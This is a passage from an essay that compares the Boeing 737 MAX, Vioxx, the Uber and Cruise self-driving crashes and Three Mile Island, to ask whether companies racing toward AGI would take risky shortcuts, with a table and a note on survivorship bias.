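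Unlike AI companies, most nuclear operators in 1979 sold electricity in their own territories at prices set by state officials, so they could share safety methods without helping a competitor. A plant that stopped for repairs lost money but didn't permanently lose its customers. No operator could win the whole market by taking a risk, and fewer breakdowns meant more electricity to sell. Tan expects a warning shot to change little by itself in a race to AGI. Three Mile Island changed a great deal, but the nuclear industry wasn't racing and already had a regulator that could shut it down.

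### How the four compare

| | Boeing | Merck | Uber and Cruise | Nuclear operators before 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from haste or thrift | Orders that might have gone to Airbus, and perhaps $3.6 billion saved on training | Perhaps $3.6 billion from sales without a prominent warning | Lower testing costs and an early place in a new market | Almost nothing |
| Warning beforehand | A simulator test in 2012 | 20 heart attacks against four in 2000 | A manager's email at Uber; blocked fire engines at Cruise | The same fault at another plant in 1977 |
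| Who suffered most | 346 people killed, and their families | Tens of thousands of patients | One pedestrian killed and one badly injured | The plant's owner |
| Cost to the firm | $18.6 billion by January 2020 | About $8 billion, plus lost sales | Both left the business | About $1 billion, plus the reactor |
| A losing bet at the time? | Yes, but nobody seems to have calculated it | Yes, unless naproxen protected the heart | Yes for Uber's smaller crews and Cruise's silence; unclear for Cruise's expansion | Yes |
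| Effect on rivals | Airbus gained | Celebrex's sales halved | Waymo gained | Every operator faced new costs |

These companies ignored warnings, explained them away or failed to pass them to the people who needed them. None of the companies chose a bet that it expected to lose. An outsider could therefore calculate that a company's bet on AGI had a negative expected value while its managers believed the value was positive.

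These histories can't show how often rushing leads to disaster, because people investigate disasters and forget the shortcuts that caused no harm. Suppose 100 companies each save $1 billion by taking the same shortcut, and each has a 5 percent chance of a disaster that costs $10 billion. About five will have disasters, and investigators will write reports about them. Anyone who reads only those reports will conclude that the shortcut was ruinous, although the 100 companies together came out about $50 billion ahead.

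Airbus also moved quickly in the race that produced the 737 MAX, but its A320neo has had nothing like the MCAS crashes. Like Boeing, Airbus put new engines on an old design to save time and money. It took about five years from launch to first delivery, some seven months less than Boeing. A congressional committee spent 18 months studying how Boeing built the MAX, but there has been no similar study of the A320neo because it has had no such crashes.
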